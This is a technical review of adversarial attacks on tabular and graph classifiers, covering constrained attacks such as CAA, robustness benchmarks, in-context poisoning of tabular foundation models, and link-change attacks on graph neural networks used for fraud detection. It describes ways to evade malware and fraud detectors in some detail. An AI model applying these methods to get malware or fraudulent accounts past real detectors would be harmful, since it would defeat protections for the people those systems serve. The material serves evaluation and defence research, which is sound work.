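A borrower can change their table row by hiding a debt, which leaves their actual finances the same, or by repaying it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) built a theory around this distinction in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, with malware as their main example. The problem space contains the real objects, such as phone apps, and the feature space contains the rows of numbers that a program computes from them. If z is an object and φ is the program, the model's input is x = φ(z).

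An attack on the features finds a changed row x + δ. The attacker then needs a real object z′ for which φ(z′) = x + δ, and there may be none. Even if one exists, φ usually can't be inverted, so the attacker has to search for z′. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

Changing the object also tends to change more of the row than the attacker intended. To give a malicious app a feature typical of harmless ones, Pierazzi and colleagues transplant code from a harmless app, along with the other code it needs to run, which adds further features. The model's input becomes x + δ + η, where η represents these side effects, which can help or spoil the attack. An applicant who repays 2,000 from savings lowers the debt to 10,000 and the ratio to 0.25, but also lowers the savings balance, which the lender may count against them.

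Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs such an attack to specify four things:

- the changes the attacker can make to the object;
- the meaning that must survive, which for malware they check with automated tests of what the program does;
- how the object will look to a person who inspects it;
- the automatic processing that the attack must survive.

Their example of the last is an earlier attack that only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. Software can detect unused permissions and remove them before the classifier reads the app.

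They prove two theorems relating attacks on the features to attacks on the real object. A successful attack on the real object exists only if a successful attack on its row of features exists under the constraints that the real domain implies. The converse holds if the attacker can also produce a valid object for every allowed row. A successful attack on a row therefore doesn't show that anyone could carry it out on the real object. If an evaluator proves that no allowed row changes the model's decision, no real attack can succeed either, as long as the allowed rows include every row a real attacker could produce. If the evaluator freezes a column that an attacker can change, the proof doesn't cover attacks that change that column.

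How much the distinction matters depends on where the columns come from. Applicants can enter almost any row they like on a form they fill in themselves, so the two spaces are nearly the same unless someone checks supporting documents. The spaces are very different for software, but this difference gives little protection. Pierazzi and colleagues automatically generated thousands of working malicious apps that evaded a leading Android malware classifier, taking a few minutes per app on average.

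### Whether a change to a table can be imperceptible

Kireev and colleagues think imperceptibility is ill-defined for tables. He, Ouyang and colleagues think it only needs a better definition, and their paper *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) proposes seven properties. The changed row should be close to the original, differ in few columns, fit the distribution of the data, and avoid changes to columns that normally vary little. It should also keep fixed columns unchanged, stay within valid ranges, and preserve relations between columns. The last three are the feasibility constraints described earlier, which Dyrmishi and colleagues keep separate from imperceptibility.

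He and colleagues calculate the first four properties and judge the others from example rows. To account for columns that vary little, they divide each change by the column's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 20,000 for income and 0.1 for a ratio, raising the income by 8,000 counts as 0.4 and lowering the ratio by 0.05 counts as 0.5. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tables, uses the same four properties to score attacks.

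He and colleagues also argue that people notice changes to a table more easily than changes to an image. They show a photograph of a koala that looks the same before and after an attack, and a diabetes record that looks obviously different. However, the differences in the record are obvious because the reader can compare both versions. A loan officer sees only the altered application, where nothing about a debt of 10,000 shows that it used to be 12,000.

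The officer could notice a row whose parts don't fit together. Itzhakev and colleagues argue that imperceptibility should depend on coherence between the columns, not on the size of the change. If an attack alters a patient's weight, for example, it must alter the body mass index to match. To test coherence, they use an anomaly detector that compares a changed row with ordinary rows of the class the model assigned to it. If the change gets a loan application approved, the application would have to resemble other approved ones. They reject inspection by experts as neither objective nor practical on a large scale. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) also puts consistency with the data ahead of small norms.

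This improves on distance, but an unusual row is not necessarily false. An anomaly detector may also flag honest applicants with unusual finances.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) cites work with a major bank and argues that imperceptibility remains important where staff check cases by hand. It also reports that nobody had compared the proposed measures of imperceptibility, including the one by Kireev and colleagues, with human judgement or with each other, and it uses L2 distance instead. *CatBack* (2025), which studies poisoning, also finds no accepted measure of this kind for tables.

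In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) state that the similarity measures used for images do not transfer to tables. Their tool, AURORA, reduces the influence of unrealistic rows on a model's robustness score, but it still decides which rows are unrealistic by their distance from the original. The limit is twice the number of categorical columns, plus the absolute medians of the numerical ones. Switching a category counts as a distance of 2, so a row with every category changed and every number left alone stays within the limit. The validity checks the paper describes cover rounding and the encoding of categories, so an application with only its ratio lowered to 0.25 would pass them.

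Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone reviews the model's decisions. If nobody does, an attacker has no reason to care how an altered row looks. If somebody does, Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the attacker's gain by the expected loss from detection. This requires an estimate of how often reviewers catch altered rows, which none of the proposed measures includes.

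## How table models are attacked and how they hold up

An attack on a table model has to change the model's decision while keeping the altered row one that could exist. Most gradient attacks on tables are image attacks with feasibility constraints added (13 of 19, by Dyrmishi and colleagues' count). The strongest tested attack of this family is the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA). It first runs a fast gradient attack, CAPGD, and then a slow genetic search, MOEVA, on the rows where CAPGD failed.

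### CAPGD: penalties and repair

Ordinary projected gradient descent raises the model's loss. CAPGD raises the loss minus a penalty for every broken constraint, as *Constrained Adaptive Attack* sets out:

L(x) = l(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ωᵢ).

Here h is the model, l its usual loss, y the true label and each ωᵢ one constraint. A penalty is zero if the row satisfies the constraint and grows with the size of the violation. The equation a = b has the penalty |a − b|, and the inequality a ≤ b has the penalty max(0, a − b). When two constraints are combined, the penalty is the sum of their penalties if both must hold, or the smaller of the two if either one is enough.

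In the Lending Club data, for example, a loan runs for 36 or 60 months, and an applicant's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. A row with a term of 40 months, 12 open accounts and 10 total accounts has a penalty of min(4, 20) + max(0, 2) = 6.

Penalties push a row towards obeying an equation but rarely make it hold exactly, so CAPGD also repairs the row in every round. For each equation with a single column on the left, it calculates the right-hand side and writes the result into that column. For example, in the loan application with an income of 40,000, a debt of 12,000 and a ratio of 0.30, a gradient step might lower the debt to 11,000 and the ratio to 0.25. The repair then sets the ratio to 11,000 / 40,000 = 0.275. It also restores fixed columns, ranges and types. It does not fix violations of inequalities between columns, such as the one on accounts, which only the penalty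 discourages.

One round goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of L and take a step along it.
2. Pull the row back to within the budget, an L2 distance of 0.5 from the original.
3. Blend this move with the previous one, in the proportion 75 to 25.
4. Repair the row.
5. At certain rounds, halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised L, or if the best value of L has stopped improving.

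CAPGD runs for ten rounds, starting once from the original row and once from a random point near it. It found valid adversarial examples for 6,597 rows on which two earlier gradient attacks had failed. One of them, LowProFool, had succeeded on at least 86% of rows in its inventors' own tests, but in this comparison, which enforced constraints, it succeeded on three rows in total.

### MOEVA: a search without gradients

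MOEVA keeps a population of altered versions of a row. In each generation, it creates 100 new versions by combining and randomly changing existing ones, then keeps 200 in total. It selects for low model confidence in the true class, closeness to the original row, and a small constraint penalty. MOEVA needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models without gradients.

CAA checks each row that CAPGD produces. If the row is valid, within the budget and misclassified, the attack on that row ends. Otherwise, CAA runs MOEVA on the original row for 100 generations.

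*Constrained Adaptive Attack* tests this on five kinds of neural network and four datasets: loans (LCLD), phishing web addresses (URL), botnet traffic (CTU) and intensive-care patients (WIDS). It attacks only rows of the class that matters most, such as phishing addresses or loans that borrowers failed to repay, so "accuracy" below means the share of those rows that the model correctly identifies.

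| Data | Network | Accuracy, no attack | After CAPGD | After MOEVA | After CAA | Seconds: CAPGD, MOEVA, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1, 50, 10 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 5, 124, 83 |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 3, 60, 57 |
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 1, 75, 17 |
| WIDS | TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 5, 77, 25 |
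| CTU | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7, 157, 182 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 4, 98, 110 |

The combination saves time when the gradient attack succeeds often, and takes slightly longer than MOEVA alone when it doesn't. On the botnet data, CAPGD failed on every row for all five networks. These rows have 756 columns and 360 constraints, including two equations that each involve 90 columns. When the researchers kept only a random tenth of the 324 simplest inequalities, CAPGD cut TabNet's accuracy to 43.0%. The attack had failed earlier because of the constraints, not because the network was more robust.

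The length of the search matters just as much, because a short search can make a weak network look robust. RLN kept 94.0% accuracy on the botnet data after 100 generations of MOEVA, but only 24.1% after 200 and 0.0% after 1,000. At the same three search lengths, VIME's accuracy was 40.8%, 6.0% and 0.2%. TabTransformer and STG stayed at about 95% even after 1,000 generations, and nobody has shown whether they are robust or whether a better search would succeed.

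A longer search can also weaken the attack. For TabTransformer on the loan data, accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% at 100 generations to 10.5% at 1,000. MOEVA balances three goals, and it apparently discarded successful rows in favour of versions that did better on another goal. With a population ten times as large, more generations no longer weakened the attack.

STG was the hardest network to fool on the loan, phishing and patient data. It learns to switch off columns it doesn't need, which may leave an attacker fewer useful columns to change, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

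### What adversarial training buys

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), by the same three researchers, uses CAA to build a public benchmark, usually called TabularBench. It evaluates more than 200 models on the four datasets above and a fifth on malware. The defences it tests are adversarial training and six ways of adding synthetic rows to the training data. The table gives some of the results for models trained without synthetic rows.

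| Data | Network | Ordinary training: no attack | Ordinary training: attacked | Adversarial training: no attack | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| LCLD | VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6% | 8.9% | 93.9% | 56.7% |
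| URL | STG | 93.3% | 58.0% | 94.3% | 90.0% |
| WIDS | TabTransformer | 75.5% | 45.9% | 77.3% | 65.1% |
| WIDS | TabNet | 79.8% | 5.3% | 98.4% | 58.4% |
| CTU | VIME | 95.1% | 40.8% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| Malware | RLN | 95.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |

On the loans dataset, the effect of adversarial training varies widely between networks. It raises TabTransformer's accuracy under attack by 62 points and also improves its accuracy on ordinary rows. It barely helps VIME, and it makes STG, which had been the most robust network on that dataset, much worse. After it, TabNet's accuracy falls to 0.0% even without an attack.

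The gains also need more scrutiny than they get. The benchmark's accuracy figures match those in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, which count only the class under attack. A useless model that flagged every row would score 100% on this measure, with or without an attack. TabNet's jump from 79.8% to 98.4% on patient data could well mean that it now predicts death for many more patients who survive. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, three networks score exactly 100.0% under attack on the same data after adversarial training with synthetic rows. The most likely explanation is that they flag every patient. Interpreting these figures also requires the false-alarm rate.

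Synthetic rows helped in most cases, but no method was consistently best. The simplest, Cutmix, makes a new row by combining half the columns of one row with half of another row of the same class. It came first in seven of the 20 combinations of network and dataset. On phishing addresses, ordinary training with synthetic rows from some generators beat adversarial training without them.

Simonetto and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on unattacked rows predicts robustness. On the loan data, the correlation was 0.15 with ordinary training and 0.76 with adversarial training. So for an ordinarily trained model, good accuracy on unattacked rows is almost no evidence of robustness. Robustness to attacks that ignore the constraints was no better a predictor of robustness to attacks that obey them.

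They call all the malware models "completely robust". I would not read much into that label, because the malware rows have 24,222 columns, most of which take part in each constraint, and RLN on botnet traffic looked nearly as robust until the search ran longer. Pierazzi and colleagues also successfully attacked a different malware classifier, using working apps.

### Fooling the model without standing out

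CAA produces possible rows but does little to keep them from looking unusual. *TabAttackBench* scores attacks on imperceptibility as well as success, but it doesn't enforce relations between columns. It tests five white-box attacks from image research on four models (logistic regression and three neural networks) and 11 datasets.

The fast gradient sign method and its two iterative relatives, including projected gradient descent, limit how much any one column can change. They often fool the model, but the rows they produce stand out. On the Adult census dataset, close to 100% of these rows were statistical outliers. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest total change, and only 14% to 46% of their rows were outliers. DeepFool best balanced fooling the model with keeping rows inconspicuous, while the Carlini-Wagner attack often made changes too small to fool the model.

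Most of the attacks also made few changes to categorical columns. Against the neural networks on the census data, every attack except projected gradient descent changed at most about 1% of these columns, although they make up 99 of the 105 columns after encoding. A low success rate on such data may therefore only mean that the attack left most of the row unchanged.

The benchmark's definition of success rate weakens the ranking because it counts every row that ends up misclassified, including those the model got wrong before the attack. Logistic regression is right on only 63.7% of rows in one physics dataset, so an attack that changed nothing would have a 36.3% success rate.

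The other problem is the imperceptibility score, in which lower is better. It is the harmonic mean of He and colleagues' four measures, which include distance and the number of columns changed. Low values dominate a harmonic mean, so one good measure can outweigh three bad ones. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.01, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 is about 0.04, whereas the ordinary average is 0.68. *TabAttackBench* justifies the harmonic mean on the grounds that its sensitivity to low values exposes weaknesses, but low values are the good ones here. The score probably makes attacks that minimise distance, such as DeepFool, look better than they are.

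### Tree ensembles and attacks by query

*TabAttackBench* includes no tree ensembles, although they are among the most popular models for tables. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the debt ratio is above 0.28, and gives the same output for every row that reaches the same end point, or leaf. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, while boosted ensembles such as XGBoost and CatBoost add up small corrections from many trees.

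Moving the ratio from 0.30 to 0.29 does not change such a tree's output, but moving it to 0.27 may change the output abruptly. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it does not show an attacker how to change the input. The attacker has to query the model with altered rows and learn from its outputs.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, July 2026) compares three attacks that don't need the model's gradients, using cybersecurity data. ZOO estimates a gradient by changing one column slightly and measuring the effect on the loss. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label and searches along the boundary between classes. The table gives accuracy averaged over budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per column.

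| Data | Model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 97.7% | 91.5% | 80.5% | 79.3% |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 98.1% | 98.0% | 65.3% | 36.2% |
| UNSW-NB15 (intrusions) | Random forest | 96.4% | 80.6% | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| UNSW-NB15 (intrusions) | XGBoost | 97.4% | 88.6% | 80.6% | 29.9% |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | Random forest | 99.8% | 65.4% | 61.9% | 49.2% |
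| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | XGBoost | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.4% | 43.8% |

Testing XGBoost with ZOO alone would make it look nearly immune, because ZOO's small test changes usually stay inside a leaf, so its estimated gradient is zero and its steps are close to random. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference on the phishing data. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack held across five random seeds on all four datasets in the study, the fourth being traffic from connected devices.

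Retraining on rows altered by Square Attack raised XGBoost's average on the phishing data from 37.2% to 75.5%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The same retraining made the random forest slightly worse on that data.

These results are good evidence that the choice of attack matters, but weaker evidence about real attackers, because the attacks ignored feasibility constraints. Rajhans and Khawarey say the phishing columns have two or three possible values. A 0-or-1 column has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so an attack with the largest budget changes it by at most 0.15, to a value that no web address can produce.

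*Constrained Adaptive Attack* gives better evidence on that point because the MOEVA attack kept its rows valid. MOEVA cut XGBoost's accuracy from 68.3% to 9.1% on loans and from 97.4% to 27.3% on phishing. The random forest's accuracy on loans fell to 22.3% under direct attack but to 5.3% when the researchers reused rows that had fooled a neural network, so the direct attack had evidently missed many adversarial examples.

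### AURORA and its threshold

AURORA, the tool that Silva and colleagues published in November 2026, runs several attacks on a model and turns the results into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 − (S + M + D) / 3.

S is the success rate of attacks that aim for a particular class, M is the share of predictions that changed, and D is the relative loss of accuracy, all in per cent. AURORA gives S and M less weight if the altered rows lie far from the originals. The weight is 1 for distances up to a threshold T. Beyond the threshold, the weight depends on x, the amount by which the distance exceeds T. It falls linearly to 0.1 at x = T, and for larger x it is T / (20(x − T/2)). Once a row is past the threshold, each invalid category adds T/10 times the number of categorical columns to its distance.

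The case study tests a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions from four columns: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. The model was 99.3% accurate on 1,000 rows. A2PM, an attack made for tables, cut accuracy to 11.3% in 0.17 seconds. HopSkipJump, with its categorical values corrected afterwards, cut accuracy to 57.3%, and ZOO produced no successful adversarial examples.

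Without the correction, HopSkipJump cut accuracy to 18.8%, but it did so with invalid rows, in which columns that should be 0 or 1 reached 247,739. The rows' typical distance was 147.22, against a threshold of 4.03, so their weight was about 0.0014. This weighting reduced the share of changed predictions from 81.8% to 0.12%.

| Attacks used | Average over attacks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A2PM and corrected attacks | 65 | 13 |
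| Uncorrected attacks | 83 | 73 |

Silva and colleagues present the second row as a warning that unsuitable attacks can make a weak model look robust, and they are right. The worst case is the figure to use because the average rises whenever someone adds an attack that doesn't work, as happened here with ZOO.

The threshold is poorly founded. Of the 4.03 in this case, the two categorical columns contribute 4 and the medians of the two numerical columns only about 0.03. A median shows where a column's values lie, not how much they vary, so it is an odd basis for deciding how far a value may plausibly move. If a table had only numerical columns centred on zero, the threshold would be close to zero and AURORA would discount nearly every change. Silva and colleagues do not test the formula against expert judgement or real attacks.

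The penalty applies only beyond the threshold, so an invalid row close to the original keeps its full weight. AURORA also doesn't adjust D, which accounts for nearly all of the 27 points lost in the worst case with uncorrected attacks, so the absurd rows still determine that score.

### Tabular foundation models

Developers train a tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, in advance on many mostly synthetic tables. To make a prediction, the model takes the new row and a set of labelled rows, called the context, as input, without training on the user's data.

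In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA on TabPFNv2 and TabICL, giving the models up to 10,000 rows of context. The attacker knew the weights and the context but could change only the row being classified. Each cell gives accuracy on the attacked class before and after the attack.

| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
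| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The foundation models are about as fragile as XGBoost and much more fragile than STG. True accuracy under attack is probably lower than measured on phishing, where it more than halved when the MOEVA attack ran for 200 generations instead of 50. Keeping a model secret offers limited protection, since on loans, rows made to fool the network VIME cut TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9% and TabICL's to 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks did.

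As a defence, Djilani and colleagues replaced rows in the context with attacked versions that kept their correct labels, without changing the model's weights. This raised accuracy under attack on loans from 9.9% to 41.2%, which they compare with 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG. The ordinary STG reaches only 66.0% even without an attack, so the adversarially trained one may simply flag more loans.

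Attackers can also target the context. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) added a copy of the row to be predicted to the context, with the wrong label. Across 30 datasets, one such copy among at most 2,400 rows flipped an average of 53% of correct predictions by TabICLv2 and 65% by TabPFN-3.5. Three copies flipped almost all of them, while copies with the correct label flipped almost none. This is poisoning rather than evasion, and it also works on random forests and CatBoost if they train on the altered data. But a foundation model reads its context when it makes a prediction, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for retraining and can delete the row afterwards. A test that changes only the row to be predicted would miss this attack.

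*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. TabPFN's average score on clean data was 0.854, against 0.828 for XGBoost, and it stayed ahead under eight kinds of attack, including poisoning, although the confidence interval for the difference includes zero for one of them. This is weak evidence that TabPFN is robust, because XGBoost itself does badly under CAA.

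### Tasks and models without measurements

All the datasets in TabularBench have two classes because Simonetto and colleagues required it, and they found only five public datasets that met all their conditions. Alparslan's 30 datasets are also binary. AURORA's case study has four classes, but it covers only one model with four columns. A model that sorts loans into seven risk grades can make more kinds of errors, and some cost far more than others. A single robust accuracy figure would not reflect those differences.

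These benchmarks don't include regression. A model that predicts a house price or a credit limit outputs a number rather than a label, so an evaluator must first decide how large an error counts as a successful attack. A 5% change in a valuation might be harmless for a tax estimate but costly for a lender with thousands of mortgages.

CAA's published tests measure only whether a phishing address can pass as harmless, not whether an attacker could get a harmless address blocked. The three studies that report CAA's results all come from researchers in Luxembourg who reuse the same few datasets, so an error in a dataset or its list of constraints would affect all three.

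Only a proof could show that no valid row within the budget changes the decisions of the botnet models that withstood 1,000 generations of search. None of these benchmarks includes such a proof.

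## Graph models, where the attacker changes links

To change a tabular model's decision about a bank account, an attacker normally has to alter that account's row. A graph model also uses data from linked accounts, so the attacker can instead alter a neighbour or add a link.

### How messages pass between neighbours

A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, such as a bank account's age and turnover. In each round, the network combines every node's list with its neighbours' lists and passes the result through learned weights. After k rounds, a node's list reflects all the nodes within k links of it. Bahi (2026) points out in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that the order of the neighbours makes no difference and that all nodes share the same weights, which lets one trained model run on graphs of any size.

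The model that researchers attack most often is the graph convolutional network (GCN). One round of it computes

H_new = σ(Â H W).

H holds the nodes' current lists, one per row, and W holds the learned weights. The function σ usually sets negative results to zero. The matrix Â records the links, with each node counted as its own neighbour. Its entry for two linked nodes is 1/√(d₁d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are their numbers of neighbours, so each neighbour contributes less to a node with many links.

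### One added link

Suppose a bank uses a much simpler model with one round and one number per account, where a higher number is more suspicious. The model averages each account's number with its neighbours' numbers and flags the account if the average is above zero. Five accounts form a chain of payments, A–B–C–D–E.

| Account | Own number | Average before | Average after adding A–D |
|---|---|---|---|
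| A | 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| D | −0.9 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| E | −0.3 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

A belongs to a fraudster, who makes a small payment to D, an honest account. The payment links A to D, which lowers A's average from (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3 to (0.2 + 0.4 − 0.9) / 3 = −0.1, so A is no longer flagged. In this five-node graph, an attacker could add any one of the six missing links or remove any one of the four existing ones. Of these ten changes, only linking A to D removes A's flag.

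The fraudster could also change a node's features. For example, setting A's own number to −0.5 brings its average to −0.05. Or they could insert a node by opening a new account with the number −0.9 and paying it from A, which has the same effect on A as the payment to D. Most research is on adding and removing links.

With two rounds of averaging, A's final value also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. On the original chain, that value is 0.4. Linking A to D lowers it to 0.125, which is too low to clear A. Linking B to D instead lowers it to 0.225, without changing A's number or any of A's links. An attack through other nodes is therefore possible, but in this case it is weaker than a direct one.

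### Why the search is hard

The usual test case is Cora, a graph of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, in which the model predicts each paper's topic. The papers form 2,708 × 2,707 / 2 = 3,665,278 pairs, and an attacker can add or remove a link between any pair. There are about 5.5 × 10³⁰ ways to pick five of these pairs, so a computer that tested a billion choices a second would need about 170 trillion years to test them all.

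Five changes is a small budget, since attacks on a whole graph often allow changes equal to 5% of the number of existing links. For Cora, which has 5,069 links, that is 253 changes, and the number of ways to choose them has more than 1,100 digits. An attack on one paper that changes only that paper's links is easier, but there are still about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose five links to change.

Projected gradient descent can't search these choices directly, because a link can't change by a small fraction.

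### From exact scores to relaxed links

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) presented Nettack, an attack that chooses link changes without using gradients. Nettack replaces the GCN with a linear model that makes the same two rounds of message passing, and calculates exactly how much each single change would help the attack on that linear model. It makes the best change, recalculates, and repeats until it has used up the budget. This greedy search can miss a pair of changes that work only together.

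Nettack could make up to two more changes than the target node had links. On a slightly larger version of Cora, it reduced the share of target papers that a GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1%. When it could alter only five neighbours of the target, 67% were still classified correctly. These are poisoning results, because the GCN was retrained on the altered graph. Direct attacks on a fixed model also fooled nearly every target.

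Zügner and colleagues also tried to make the changes hard to notice. The altered graph had to keep nearly the same distribution of links per node, and the attack could add a word to a paper only if it fitted the words already in the abstract. Without the rule about words, the attack added "david" to papers on neural networks.

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) presented Metattack, which does use gradients. It treats links as continuous numbers, computes how changing each one would affect the model's loss after training, and then adds or removes the link expected to raise that loss most. Changing 5% of the links raised a GCN's error from 16.6% to 24.5%. Metattack is also a poisoning attack, and its damage comes from training on the modified graph. When Zügner and Günnemann trained a GCN on the original graph and tested it on a version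 with 25% of the links modified, accuracy fell only from 85% to 83%. Metattack's poisoning results are therefore weak evidence about evasion.

Later attacks relax the problem for the whole search by assigning each possible change a probability of being made. Gradient steps adjust all the probabilities at once, and a projection keeps their sum within the budget. During the search, the model therefore processes graphs with fractional links, which can't exist. At the end, the attack samples several sets of changes according to the probabilities and keeps the most damaging one.

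This method needs a number for every pair of nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) report in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that an attack on PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers, takes about 20 GB of memory. Their own attack, PR-BCD, works on a random block of pairs, keeps the promising ones and replaces the rest with new random pairs. With it, they attacked single nodes in a graph of 111 million nodes, and all nodes at once in a graph of 2.5 million.

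Geisler and colleagues also found that many earlier attacks on whole graphs used many of their allowed link changes on nodes that were already misclassified. These attacks maximised the average loss, which keeps rising as the prediction for such a node gets worse. A loss that concentrates on nodes near the decision boundary could double an attack's strength.

### EvA, a search without gradients

A gradient gives the effect of a very small change to one link, but an attack adds or removes several whole links. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) shows cases where the gradient predicts a lower loss but the full change raises it. It also shows pairs of changes that each lower the loss alone but raise it together.

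EvA uses a genetic algorithm instead, much as MOEVA does for tables.

1. Create a population of random candidates, each a list of links to switch that is no longer than the budget.
2. Apply each candidate to the graph, run the model, and measure its accuracy on the attacked nodes.
3. Keep the candidates that leave the lowest accuracy, and combine parts of their lists into new candidates.
4. Randomly replace some links in the new lists, choosing only links that touch an attacked node the model still classifies correctly.
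5. Go back to step 2.

EvA reduced accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best previous attack. It also improves with more computing time and memory, whereas PR-BCD barely improves with either. In attacks on single nodes with up to ten changes, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes of a citation graph and EvA failed on two. PR-BCD did better when only one change was allowed, presumably because there were no interactions between changes for it to miss.

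Dai and colleagues tried genetic search on graphs as a baseline in 2018 and found it weak, and few others pursued it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute the weakness to design details. With a 10% budget, an early version of their search that scored candidates by the usual loss left accuracy at 76.9%. Scoring candidates by accuracy instead lowered it to 48.3%, and choosing the replacement links more carefully lowered it further, to 42.0%.

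EvA has to run the model a great many times, which a real target might not allow. It also needs the true labels of the attacked nodes to calculate accuracy. It is therefore better suited to evaluators than to most attackers.

### Defences retested

Three years after Tramèr and colleagues tested image defences with adaptive attacks, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues did the same for graph defences in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023). They sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven, usually the most cited in each category. They then designed attacks against each one. Almost none of the 49 had previously been tested against an adaptive attack. Most developers had instead computed an attack on an ordinary GCN and tested their own model on the altered graph.

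The adaptive attacks lowered robustness by 40% on average. This is a relative fall in a score that combines accuracy over many budgets, not a fall of 40 points in accuracy. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others performed about the same as it. Mujkanovic and colleagues had already adjusted each defence's settings in its favour.

Two of the defences show how such failures happen. Jaccard-GCN deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features, because earlier attacks tended to add such links. An attacker who knows this can add links between similar nodes instead, and the researchers had a first version of that attack working in half an hour. SVD-GCN reduces the table of links to its broadest patterns, which removes most changes made by ordinary attacks. After three days' work, the researchers had an attack that favoured changes likely to survive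 this step. It brought accuracy below 24% by changing 2% of the links.

They left out adversarial training, so the study doesn't show whether the most durable defence for images also works for graphs. Akhondzadeh and colleagues warn that earlier results on adversarial training for graphs may be misleading. In a common test setup, the model sees the whole unaltered graph during training and can look perfectly robust by memorising it. When they tested on nodes the model had not seen, adversarial training with EvA's attacks added little robustness.

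### What a certificate covers

Some graph models can be proved to withstand a limited number of link changes. Randomized smoothing runs the model on many copies of the graph, each with random links added and removed, and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no change to the links within a stated limit can alter the result. This guarantee holds only with high probability because the number of copies is finite.

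In the setting that Akhondzadeh and colleagues studied, a certificate covers up to three removed links and no added ones. But attackers often prefer to add links, and additions made up about 80% of Metattack's changes. The vote also requires a lot of noise. In one experiment, each copy of the graph lost each existing link with probability 0.4 and gained each missing link with probability 0.001. In a graph of 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, this removes about 3,200 links and adds about 3,900 false ones per copy.

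Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA to reduce the number of nodes with a certificate. The smoothed model's accuracy stayed the same, so a check on labelled nodes would not have revealed the attack. The mathematics still holds, because a certificate covers small changes to the graph it was computed for. If someone has already altered the graph, the certificate applies to small changes from the altered version.

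### The benchmark of May 2026

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, compared seven attacks on ordinary and defended models, using six graphs and 453,461 training runs. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because researchers often tested a new attack under better conditions than its rivals, on a single division of the data, or against untuned models. Tuning alone changed one attack's misclassification rate by about 15 points on average. On two of the citation graphs, tuned models were generally easier to fool, while on PubMed some were harder.

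The choice of target nodes also mattered. Most studies copied Nettack's selection of ten nodes the model classified with the most confidence, ten it classified with the least and 20 random ones. Because most nodes in a citation graph have few links, this selection contains few well-connected nodes. Ngo and colleagues added the ten nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest. The attacks made ordinary models misclassify only 5% to 28% of the well-connected nodes.

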